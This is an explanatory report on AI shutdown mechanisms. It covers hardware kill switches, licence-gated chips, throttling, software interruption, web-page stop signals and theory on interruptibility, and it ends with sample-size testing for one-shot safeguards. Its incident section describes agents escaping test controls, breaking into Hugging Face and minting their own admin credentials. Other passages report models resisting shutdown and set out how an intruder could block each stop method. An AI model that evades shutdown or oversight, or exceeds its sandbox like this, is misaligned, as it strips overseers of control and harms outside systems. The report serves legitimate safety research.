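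Sensors in the enclosure detect the break-in. One type measures the resistance or capacitance of a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the wall, so drilling changes the reading. Others respond to radiation, laser light, changes in temperature or disturbances in the supply voltage. A battery keeps the sensors working after someone unplugs the chip.

These sensors, like an overvoltage crowbar, would not react to a misbehaving AI agent, so an AI kill switch would need a separate trigger.

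Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable the chip permanently.

**Voltage surge.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and, when a sensor detects tampering, discharge into critical parts of the chip. This deliberately damages the chip with an overvoltage, which a crowbar protects against by shorting the rail. The method suits existing accelerators because it needs fairly simple extra circuitry and no change to the main chip.

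A rough calculation suggests that the capacitors need not be large. Suppose 10,000 µF charged to 12 V, which stores only 0.72 J, discharges into a 0.8 V core rail with 1,000 µF of its own. Ignoring losses in the wiring, the two settle at a common voltage of:

V = (0.010 × 12 + 0.001 × 0.8) ÷ 0.011 ≈ 11 V

That is about eleven times the absolute maximum for the AMD chips described earlier. The regulator would turn on its low-side MOSFETs to drain the rail, but the coils in their path would slow the drain, and the chip's thin insulating layers would probably break down before the rail drained. If the switch in this arrangement failed as a short circuit, it would destroy the chip even with no attacker present.

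**Antifuses.** Designers would spread thousands or millions of antifuses, one-way elements that change from insulator to conductor, across the chip and make it depend on a particular pattern of them. If someone tampered with the chip, a high voltage would program the antifuses in bulk and spoil the pattern. The computing circuits might survive undamaged, but the chip could never run again. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but it has to be part of the chip's design from the start, and an attacker might disable the high-voltage source first.

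**Nanothermite** is a reactive material that burns very fast and very hot. A small electrical pulse would ignite a layer of it on the chip's surface, and the heat would destroy the circuits underneath. Petrie and Aarne describe it as more experimental than the other two.

The closest products on sale are small modules that guard cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. These modules protect their keys by erasing them, which is much easier than destroying a large processor. An AI accelerator also gives off up to 1,200 W, so the walls of its enclosure have to let heat out while keeping tools from getting in. Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

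A less destructive version would destroy a key instead of the chip. The chip would need this key, generated from the enclosure's electrical properties, to decrypt its firmware, the built-in code that runs its basic functions. Tampering would change those properties and destroy the key. However, an attacker with one decrypted copy of the firmware could revive every chip of that type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy.

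False trips would be expensive. If one enclosure in 10,000 tripped by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose ten a year. Repairs are another problem because, for security, nobody should open an enclosure once it is sealed. An enclosure that holds many accelerators therefore needs spares inside to take over from those that fail.

### Chips that need a licence to run

A licence scheme can disable a chip without destroying it. The quickest version would use new firmware that stops the accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews its authorisation. But an attacker would have only one check to defeat. Attackers have defeated similar checks by disturbing a chip's supply voltage at the moment it verifies a signature, so that it accepts a false one.

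Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of separate checks instead. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some piece of logic that the chip cannot do without. A licence works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
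2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. Another circuit on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
5. Each block checks its licence with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
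6. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic until a new licence arrives.

The public key can verify a signature but cannot create one, so an attacker who reads it out of the chip gains nothing.

The nonces prevent replay, in which an attacker saves an old licence and submits it again. An old licence matches only its own nonce, and the block has since generated a new one. With 128 bits, a repeat is extremely unlikely. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is:

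3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

Petrie gives 10⁻²⁵ because of a slip in the multiplication, but the difference has no practical effect.

The controlled logic can be very simple. One block might add numbers, while another routes packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address. If even a few blocks stop working, the chip produces wrong results. An attacker would therefore have to bypass the blocks one by one without damaging the logic beside them. The usual tool for editing a circuit is a focused ion beam, but most of these tools can't resolve the transistors on the most advanced chips.

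Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block in case one has a hidden flaw. One kind avoids the need for random numbers by combining its serial number with a counter. It programs an antifuse each time it accepts a licence, so daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses. Another needs no cryptography because it shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

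The design works as a dead-man switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, perhaps inside a shielded room with no network. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network link does not stop legitimate work, but this means a dangerous system could also keep running for days after the authoriser refuses to renew its licence.

Cutting the power could remove that delay. The allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers on, so even a brief power cut would stop every chip until it received new licences. This would also make ordinary blackouts worse, since a site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million signatures before it could resume work.

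Petrie aims mainly to stop a group with perhaps a billion dollars to spend from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a nation-state is a more ambitious goal. Some organisations may object to sending out the nonces, about 10 kilobytes per request by his estimate, from data centres they keep off the internet.

### Stopping or slowing a chip on command

A licence scheme acts when messages stop arriving. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, instead describes a trusted monitor outside the chip that disables or slows the chip by sending it a 64-byte message. A small module on the chip authenticates the message with a stored secret key and uses a counter to reject replays. Software on the chip has no interface for bypassing the module.

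Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly one microsecond at the 1.41 GHz of an NVIDIA A100. The cryptographic circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Forzani implemented the module for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in register-transfer-level code, which describes a circuit in enough detail to simulate it. Authentication, replay rejection and switching the chip between states all worked. Nobody has yet made the module in silicon.

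This switch can act within microseconds of an order, but only if the order arrives, so a thief could defeat it by keeping the chip away from the monitor. In the terms used earlier, it is energise-to-trip, while licensing is de-energise-to-trip. The secret key is another weakness, because anyone who extracted it could forge the stop message, at least for chips that share the key.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that a full shutdown is often the wrong response. It suits a threat that is certain and severe, but operators will usually be unsure whether a model is dangerous. Shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. They propose slowing the chip in proportion to how strongly operators suspect the model.

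Their four controls restrict the chip's memory system. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, and the fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside each processing core. The table shows how much performance fell at the strongest setting tested, which was one-eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay. A language model first processes its prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece, and the controls affect these two phases very differently.

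| Control | Processing the prompt | Generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Lower L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer accesses to core memory | 63% | 17% |

An operator would have to combine controls to slow both phases. Most of the six non-AI programs in the tests, which covered graphics, scientific computing and format conversion, slowed much less than the language-model code, but switching off processing cores slowed almost everything. Each control would need at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number on a GPU.

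All the performance figures come from a software simulation of NVIDIA's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. The slowest control took about 80,000 cycles to reach its full effect. At 1.41 GHz this is 57 microseconds, although Ma and Forzani give it as about 50 milliseconds.

An 80% cut leaves the model running at a fifth of its normal speed, so a harmful task that would normally take one hour would take five. That gives staff time to investigate, but it does not prevent the harm if they fail to act. Someone with five times as many chips could make up much of the loss. Ma and Forzani criticise full shutdown as a single point of failure, but their own controls also need a trigger, and anyone who seized it could slow every chip that responds to it.

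### The case against a built-in switch

The strongest public opposition comes from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a permanent remote control would be very useful to hackers and hostile governments. Good security relies on several layers of protection so that no one flaw can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point from which an intruder could disable many machines. NVIDIA's GPUs also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a wrongful shutdown could endanger lives.

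NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but the government could obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users trusted it less because the government had access. NVIDIA expects a GPU kill switch to damage trust in American technology in the same way.

NVIDIA also rejects the comparison between a hardwired kill switch and a phone that its owner can wipe remotely. The phone's owner chooses and controls that feature, whereas the user could not control a hardwired kill switch. NVIDIA likens the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer should not be driving. The company prefers monitoring and repair software that works with the customer's knowledge and consent.

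NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers have reason to avoid a chip that another government can turn off. That reason also supports the point about trust. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the post after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips.

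Petrie published his design a month later and addresses several of the same dangers without mentioning the post. To guard against theft of the signing key, he proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign, keeping their keys in secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also proposes storing encrypted backups in several places in case the keys are destroyed. If the network fails, operators could send nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device. To address the fear of secret backdoors, Petrie and Aarne propose open designs, which outsiders could compare with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

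These answers deal with secrecy better than with control. Thousands of security blocks make it hard for an owner to escape the switch, but the same authoriser controls them all. A stolen signing key would let a thief run chips without permission, but would not by itself let the thief turn off anyone else's. The easier way to shut down other people's chips is to stop their licences, which the authoriser can do by refusing to sign. A government that controlled the authoriser could use this power against a rival country or an unpopular company.

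Sharing the power to sign licences helps, but how much depends on the voting rule. If five bodies held keys and any three could sign, a thief would need three keys to forge a licence, and three bodies would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five had to sign, forgery would be harder, but any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing. Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser open but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. NVIDIA's objection will remain serious until someone proposes an authority that chip buyers in rival countries would trust.

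The concern about hospitals and air-traffic control is easier to address. Petrie proposes the blocks for AI accelerators, and manufacturers could leave them out of chips for medical and safety equipment.

### A kill signal for every device

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, propose extending the kill switch from accelerators to every device, in case an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than people, spreads to computers around the world. Governments would require each device to contain separate hardware that receives a kill signal. In an emergency, the law would allow the destruction of any device without this hardware.

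The signal would normally leave the device intact. It is meant to return control to the user, erase or lock away the ASI's data, and prevent reinfection. Destroying the hardware is a last resort because people need their computers. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's plan goes further than disabling accelerators by targeting memory, since an ASI's stored files would survive a power cut.

The proposal would put encryption keys and security checks in hardware that the main processor cannot reach, to keep the ASI from forging or blocking the signal. It also includes dead-man switches in case the ASI kills or bribes the people responsible. Older devices and storage media are an acknowledged problem because nobody can prepare them in advance.

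In a published reply to the pair's companion paper on the kill signal, a critic argues that the plan would fail at almost every step. A superintelligence would hide until discovery no longer threatened it, so people would learn of the danger too late. No radio message can erase an unplugged drive, since erasing takes energy, and the essential ideas behind an ASI might survive on paper. Both the people sending the signal and the public could be deceived, and the public might then resist the destruction of its computers. The critic also doubts that governments could ever coordinate such a project, and adds that a civilisation capable of it would not have released a dangerous ASI.

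The objections about scale are convincing against a plan that has to reach every computer on Earth. They are weaker against a switch in AI accelerators, which a few companies make and large models need in great numbers. The objection about deception applies to both, because a valid signature confirms who sent a message but not that the sender's information was true.

### What exists so far

Of the designs in this section, those from Princeton have gone through the most testing, all of it in simulation.

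| Design | Who or what can restore the chip | Development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage surge, antifuses or nanothermite | Nobody; the owner needs a new chip | Proposals for accelerators |
| Security blocks | The authoriser, with new licences | A design on paper |
| Authenticated stop message | The monitor, with another message | Simulated circuits for two GPU designs |
| Memory throttling | Whoever controls the trigger | Simulation of an A100 |
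| Worldwide kill signal | The user, unless the device is destroyed | A proposal |

Some of the surrounding parts are more developed. Antifuse memory is a standard chip component, and companies already sell tamper-responding enclosures for cryptographic modules. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype of their guarantee system that measures an accelerator's power use. Work on the security blocks has also continued. Ma and Forzani cite an online repository about them, which Petrie and Peter Drotos released in 2026.

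Even a finished design would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. If manufacturers started in October 2026, chips without the switch would drop out of frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between mid-2030 and late 2034. NVIDIA has said it will never build such a switch.

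## Software-level interruption and how it compares

Operators normally stop an AI system with a command, which leaves the hardware unharmed. They can end a program, revoke an agent's credentials or shut down a server remotely. These commands work only if the computer receiving them carries them out, and an agent that has broken into that computer may have changed how it responds to them.

### Five places to send the command

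The mildest measure is to tell the model to stop, which works only if the model receives the instruction, interprets it correctly and complies. Long tasks make this less reliable, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the surrounding software may condense earlier text to make room. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an agent could lose important constraints this way. Operators may need to repeat them, and the NCSC advises against relying on instructions alone.

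A stronger measure is to end the running program, called a process. The operating system can do this whether or not the program cooperates. On Linux, the operator can use one command to ask a program to exit, which lets it save its work first, or another to end it without giving it a chance to respond. This works only if the operating system is intact and the operator finds every relevant process, including any that the agent started itself. Many data centres also run supervising software that restarts any program that stops, so the operator has to stop the program through the supervisor.

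That supervisor can fail too. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts, stops and moves programs across many machines. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes how a new monitoring tool overwhelmed the Kubernetes control plane, the part that receives commands. The outage began four minutes after OpenAI installed the tool, and no attacker was involved. Anyone who needed the control plane to stop an agent during that time might have received no response.

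An operator can also leave the agent running but cut off its access to other systems by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in) and blocking its network connections. The agent must not control the systems that check credentials and filter traffic, and the operator has to know every credential the agent holds. Some credentials can't be revoked before they expire, so the NCSC recommends short-lived ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A credential that must be renewed every 15 minutes works much like the dead-man timer described earlier.

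Companies already sell software that interrupts AI agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials the agent needs. The vendor claims that the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can apply only to credentials that the product controls.

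Many data centres run virtual machines, software imitations of complete computers. A program called a hypervisor sits below their operating systems and runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. It can freeze a virtual machine regardless of what is happening inside, and save the contents of its memory for investigators. This method depends on the security of the hypervisor and its management software. If an agent escapes from its virtual machine into the hypervisor, the operator can no longer rely on this method.

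The last software measure is to power off the server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that runs on standby power and usually has its own network connection. It can switch off the main power even if the server's operating system has crashed or an intruder has taken it over. The controller's software, passwords and network have to be secure, because an intruder who gets into the controller can block the command or switch the server back on. Software can also reach some of the voltage and power controls described in earlier sections, so a hardware control is not necessarily independent of software.

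Each of these measures can override the ones before it, but tends to stop more work at once. Even a power-off affects only one server. A powerful AI system runs across many, as Axios notes, so the operator also needs an accurate list of where the system's copies are.

### Stop signals on web pages

Sometimes the person who wants to stop an agent has no access to the computer it runs on. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether a website owner could stop a harmful agent by placing text on a page. Its benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 harmful instructions covering eight kinds of misuse, such as collecting personal data and spreading misinformation. The test software inserted a stop signal into the second page of every run, so any agent that had not already refused the task would read it.

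The most effective type of signal, text that an automated search had composed, stopped an average of 47% of the runs that reached it across all models and set-ups. Its best result was 98%, with an agent based on the model Grok-4.3. A handwritten command to stop averaged 46%, and a notice citing computer-crime laws averaged 23%. When the agents had prior instructions to ignore such signals, the search-composed text stopped only 16% of runs.

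The signals also stopped harmless agents, so they cannot serve as a selective kill switch. Agents based on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of 250 legitimate tasks without a signal, 22% with the search-composed text and less than 1% with the handwritten command.

Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested harmless agents with only one model. They also guaranteed that the agent would see the signal, whereas a real agent might never visit the page. If half of all harmful agents visited the page and 47% of those stopped, the signal would stop fewer than a quarter of them. These figures do not apply to an operator who can end the process, but they show how much an operator who can only request a stop relies on the model to comply.

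### Safely interruptible agents

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that several language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, even after being told to allow it. Researchers had raised this possibility years earlier, partly out of concern that an agent might learn to avoid interruption because it reduced the agent's reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. Suppose fetching a box earns 1 point and sorting one earns 0.6. If rain interrupts half the trips and an interrupted trip earns nothing, fetching averages only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. By stopping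 the robot to keep it dry, the person has unintentionally changed the task it learns.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a period in which the operator's choice of action replaces the agent's. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as would be best in a world without interruptions. Such an agent learns neither to avoid the operator nor to seek interruptions.

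Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of what follows. They differ in the second part:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the immediate reward r is 0, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and the operator's replacement is worth 0. If the operator intervenes half the time, Q-learning still estimates 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best next action even when the operator replaces it. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so its estimate averages 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong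 prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not, and they give a modified version of Sarsa that is.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the override works, that the number of possible situations is finite, and that the agent keeps trying every action in each of them. The operator may interrupt more and more often, but must leave the agent enough uninterrupted time to continue learning. The result describes long-run behaviour, so it guarantees nothing about the first interruption.

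These conditions fit a robot that someone stops and restarts many times, but they fit a permanent shutdown poorly, because an agent that never runs again learns nothing from it. The guarantee for Q-learning also does not carry over to language models, because developers mostly train them with other methods. The work is still a useful warning that frequent interruptions during training can teach a system to avoid them.

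### The Off-Switch Game

An agent that plans ahead might resist a shutdown it has never experienced. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when such an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. They imagine a robot considering an action that is worth an amount U to a person. U may be negative, and the robot is unsure of its value. The robot has three options:

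- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

A person who knows U and chooses well allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. This gives the basic inequality:

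E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality always holds because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone rather than acting at once. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain it nothing.

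People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if the person's error rate, ε, is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure of a good outcome would do better to wait only if the person erred less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only if the person's error rate is lower than its own expected error rate.

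The argument assumes that the robot values exactly what the person values, that it estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well, and that waiting has no downside. A robot with a different goal has no reason to wait for a person's correction, and one that is confidently wrong will expect no benefit from waiting. A robot that can give the person false information can also mislead someone who would otherwise have chosen well. Nobody has shown that current language models meet these conditions, so the game explains why uncertainty could make an AI system accept shutdown but does not guarantee that it will.

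### Making shutdown the goal

Both of these approaches try to make an AI system tolerate shutdown. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* instead considers making shutdown the system's main goal. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine sent to fetch coffee cannot succeed once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch. A machine whose goal is to be switched off does not have this reason.

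Conitzer gives the system a second goal, which is to do useful work if it cannot reach the switch. A weak system therefore does useful work, while one powerful enough to be dangerous reaches the switch and turns itself off. The arrangement would trigger at a set level of capability, much as a safety valve opens at a set pressure. It also does not rely on people to recognise the danger and give up the benefits of a useful system.

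The design puts the system inside two sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what software can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple off switch just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Any dangerous ability should give the system an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, operators could set up a website that shuts the system down when it visits. A system that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its main goal of being shut down before using that access for anything else.

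Conitzer does not claim that this will necessarily work, and he raises several objections:

- The system might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off.
- It might lack the skill to escape but still be able to manipulate people, in which case the inner sandbox is too strong.
- Its training might have taught it to complete every task, so that it delays shutdown until it has finished the second goal.
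- Operators might respond to a shutdown by restarting the system with a stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this until it is dangerous.

The third objection matters most for current models, because developers cannot write a goal into them directly. A prompt is only one influence on what a language model does, and training may produce a goal that resembles the intended one only under test conditions. The fourth objection concerns people and applies to any shutdown that operators can reverse. An irreversible actuator would make restarting more expensive, but the same operators could load the model onto other hardware.

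### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI concludes that the agents attacked other systems in an attempt to solve the test. Its account gives these dates:

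- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the test environment. Staff traced it to the agents, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **8 July:** Agents got around the controls that were meant to keep them off the public internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident, without knowing who was responsible.
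- **19 July:** OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity inside its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert on 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. A faster shutdown mechanism would have made no difference during those days because nobody was trying to trigger a shutdown. The alert on 27 June came early enough to prevent the attack, but staff decided to let the test continue.

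The containment was done largely in software. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. Agents had also recovered a signing key that let them issue themselves new administrator passes, so cancelling the existing passes would not have been enough.

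Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away its weights. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more saved version that had been handling a small amount of traffic. A hardware switch would have had the same problem, since it can stop only the machines that someone knows to include.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident on 28 July. According to AISI, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project and stopped all related tests. Staff responded much faster than in the OpenAI case, but the agent had already acted outside the test system. Infosecurity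 Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports an earlier warning that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review them.

### Thirty minutes and one microsecond

In response to the incident, OpenAI adopted the 30-minute rule described earlier. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is a false alarm, so they no longer need proof of danger to stop a test. The rule would probably have led to a pause after the 27 June alert, although staff who thought the activity harmless might still have called the alert a false alarm.

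Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process can take an hour. OpenAI is also building a system that applies the dead-man principle to the responders, automatically ending a test if the staff on call do not respond.

A crowbar's sensing chip can respond in about one microsecond. The ratio between the two times is:

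30 minutes ÷ 1 microsecond = 1,800 ÷ 0.000001 = 1.8 billion

The time staff have to decide is nearly two billion times as long as the crowbar's trigger delay. If a software command takes ten seconds to stop an agent after the decision, replacing it with a crowbar would shorten the total from 1,810 seconds to 1,800, or by about half of one percent. Detection and decision usually account for most of the time a shutdown takes, so better monitoring or an automatic pause would save far more time than a faster switch.

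Automatic stopping would remove most of the 30 minutes, but it relies on the monitor being right. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's chain of thought. Fortune points out that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in it.

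The NCSC's guidance of 20 August 2026, which followed several incidents of this kind, recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the computers that run the model. Without a model, an agent program cannot choose its next step, though scripts it has already started elsewhere will continue. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene.

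### Software and hardware compared

The last column of the table below concerns an intruder, human or AI, with administrator rights over the computers running the AI system. Times are measured from when someone gives the order, and the software times are rough estimates.

| Method | Time to act | What it stops | What reverses it | Can staff test it in service? | Could the intruder block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
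| Asking the model to stop | Seconds or longer | One agent | A new instruction | Yes | Yes, and the model may not comply |
| Ending the process | Usually seconds | One program | Restarting it | Yes | Yes |
| Revoking credentials and network access | Seconds, or until a credential expires | One agent or account | Restoring access | Yes | Yes, with rights over the systems that control access |
| Halting the virtual machine | Seconds | Everything in that virtual machine | Resuming it | Yes | Only with control of the hypervisor or its management software |
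| Powering off through the management controller | Seconds | One server | A power-on command | Yes, after moving other work away | Yes, if the intruder can reach the controller |
| Opening a breaker | Milliseconds to about a minute, depending on stored energy | A rack, a row or more | Closing the breaker | Yes, but each test interrupts the load | Not if a person opens it by hand |
| Crowbar with a fuse | Microseconds to fire; longer for the fuse | Everything on that supply | Replacing the fuse | The trigger only; a full test costs a fuse | Not if the trigger has its own wiring |
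| Destroying the chip | Probably under a millisecond | One chip and the work on it | A new chip | No | Not if the trigger has its own wiring |

Software interruption is the most selective method. Suppose a suspicious agent uses eight GPUs in a rack of 72. Ending its process leaves the other 64 working. Opening the rack's breaker stops all 72, and opening the breaker for a 2 MW row stops about 1,150. Destroying only the eight chips would be more precise than opening a breaker, but the owner would have to replace them.

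Being able to undo a shutdown also makes the decision easier. If ignoring a real alarm would cause a loss H, stopping costs C, and the alarm has a probability p of being real, stopping is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose an alarm warns of a possible $10 million loss. A pause that costs $1,000 in delayed work is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.01%. Destroying a rack of 72 accelerators at $40,000 each costs about $2.9 million, so the chance would have to exceed 29%. Staff would need much stronger evidence, and gathering it would lengthen the slowest part of the process. A crowbar that blows a cheap fuse falls between these cases because its main costs are the lost work and the technician's time.

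Staff can also practise a software shutdown. A weekly drill could halt a real agent and resume it ten minutes later, which would test whether the command works, whether staff have the access they need and whether they know whom to call. Halting a virtual machine can also preserve evidence, because the hypervisor can save the memory that a power cut would erase. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack partly through Hugging Face credentials that its staff found in preserved files.

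Hardware switches have the advantage over software ones when an intruder controls the software. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over a cluster of the company's machines, but staff still regained control with software commands. This is only limited evidence that software would be enough against a hostile system. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to solve a test, and an agent trying to stay on might have used the same rights to lock the staff out.

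Against such an agent, a breaker that a person opens by hand has much of the crowbar's independence, and a technician can close it again without a spare part. The crowbar is faster, but that rarely matters when a decision takes minutes. The crowbar is also harder to reverse, since someone has to bring a new fuse, whereas a motorised breaker might close on a remote command. A padlock on a manual breaker would provide much of the same protection against reclosing without damaging anything.

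## Testing a safeguard that can be used only once

Testing a melting fuse or a chip's self-destruct circuit uses it up, and nobody has ever fired the unit that replaces it. Staff therefore cannot rehearse this kind of shutdown on the system they may need to stop, as they could every week with a software shutdown. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) describes the same problem with the explosive devices in spacecraft, which, unlike relays, cannot be flown after a successful test.

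Testers can fire a sample from a batch and infer how the rest would behave. They can also test the trigger of an installed unit while keeping its actuator from firing.

### How many units to fire

Let R be the reliability of a batch, meaning the fraction of units that fire when they should. The chance that n units in a row all fire is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, a tester needs a sample so large that a batch no better than R would rarely pass:

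Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To demonstrate 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the tester has to fire 299 units without a failure. For 99.9% reliability the number is 2,995, a figure also given in the documentation for the Python package reliability. At 95% confidence, the number of firings is roughly 3 ÷ (1 − R), where R is the required reliability, so cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many firings.

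The 95% means that a batch with a true reliability of only 99% would pass the 299 firings about one time in twenty. Even a batch that is 99.9% reliable, with a tenth of the permitted failure rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 firings. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 firings. ASTM, a standards organisation, describes a test plan as a sample size, a test time and a maximum number of failures. Testers should settle all three before they start, because otherwise they can keep firing until the result looks good.

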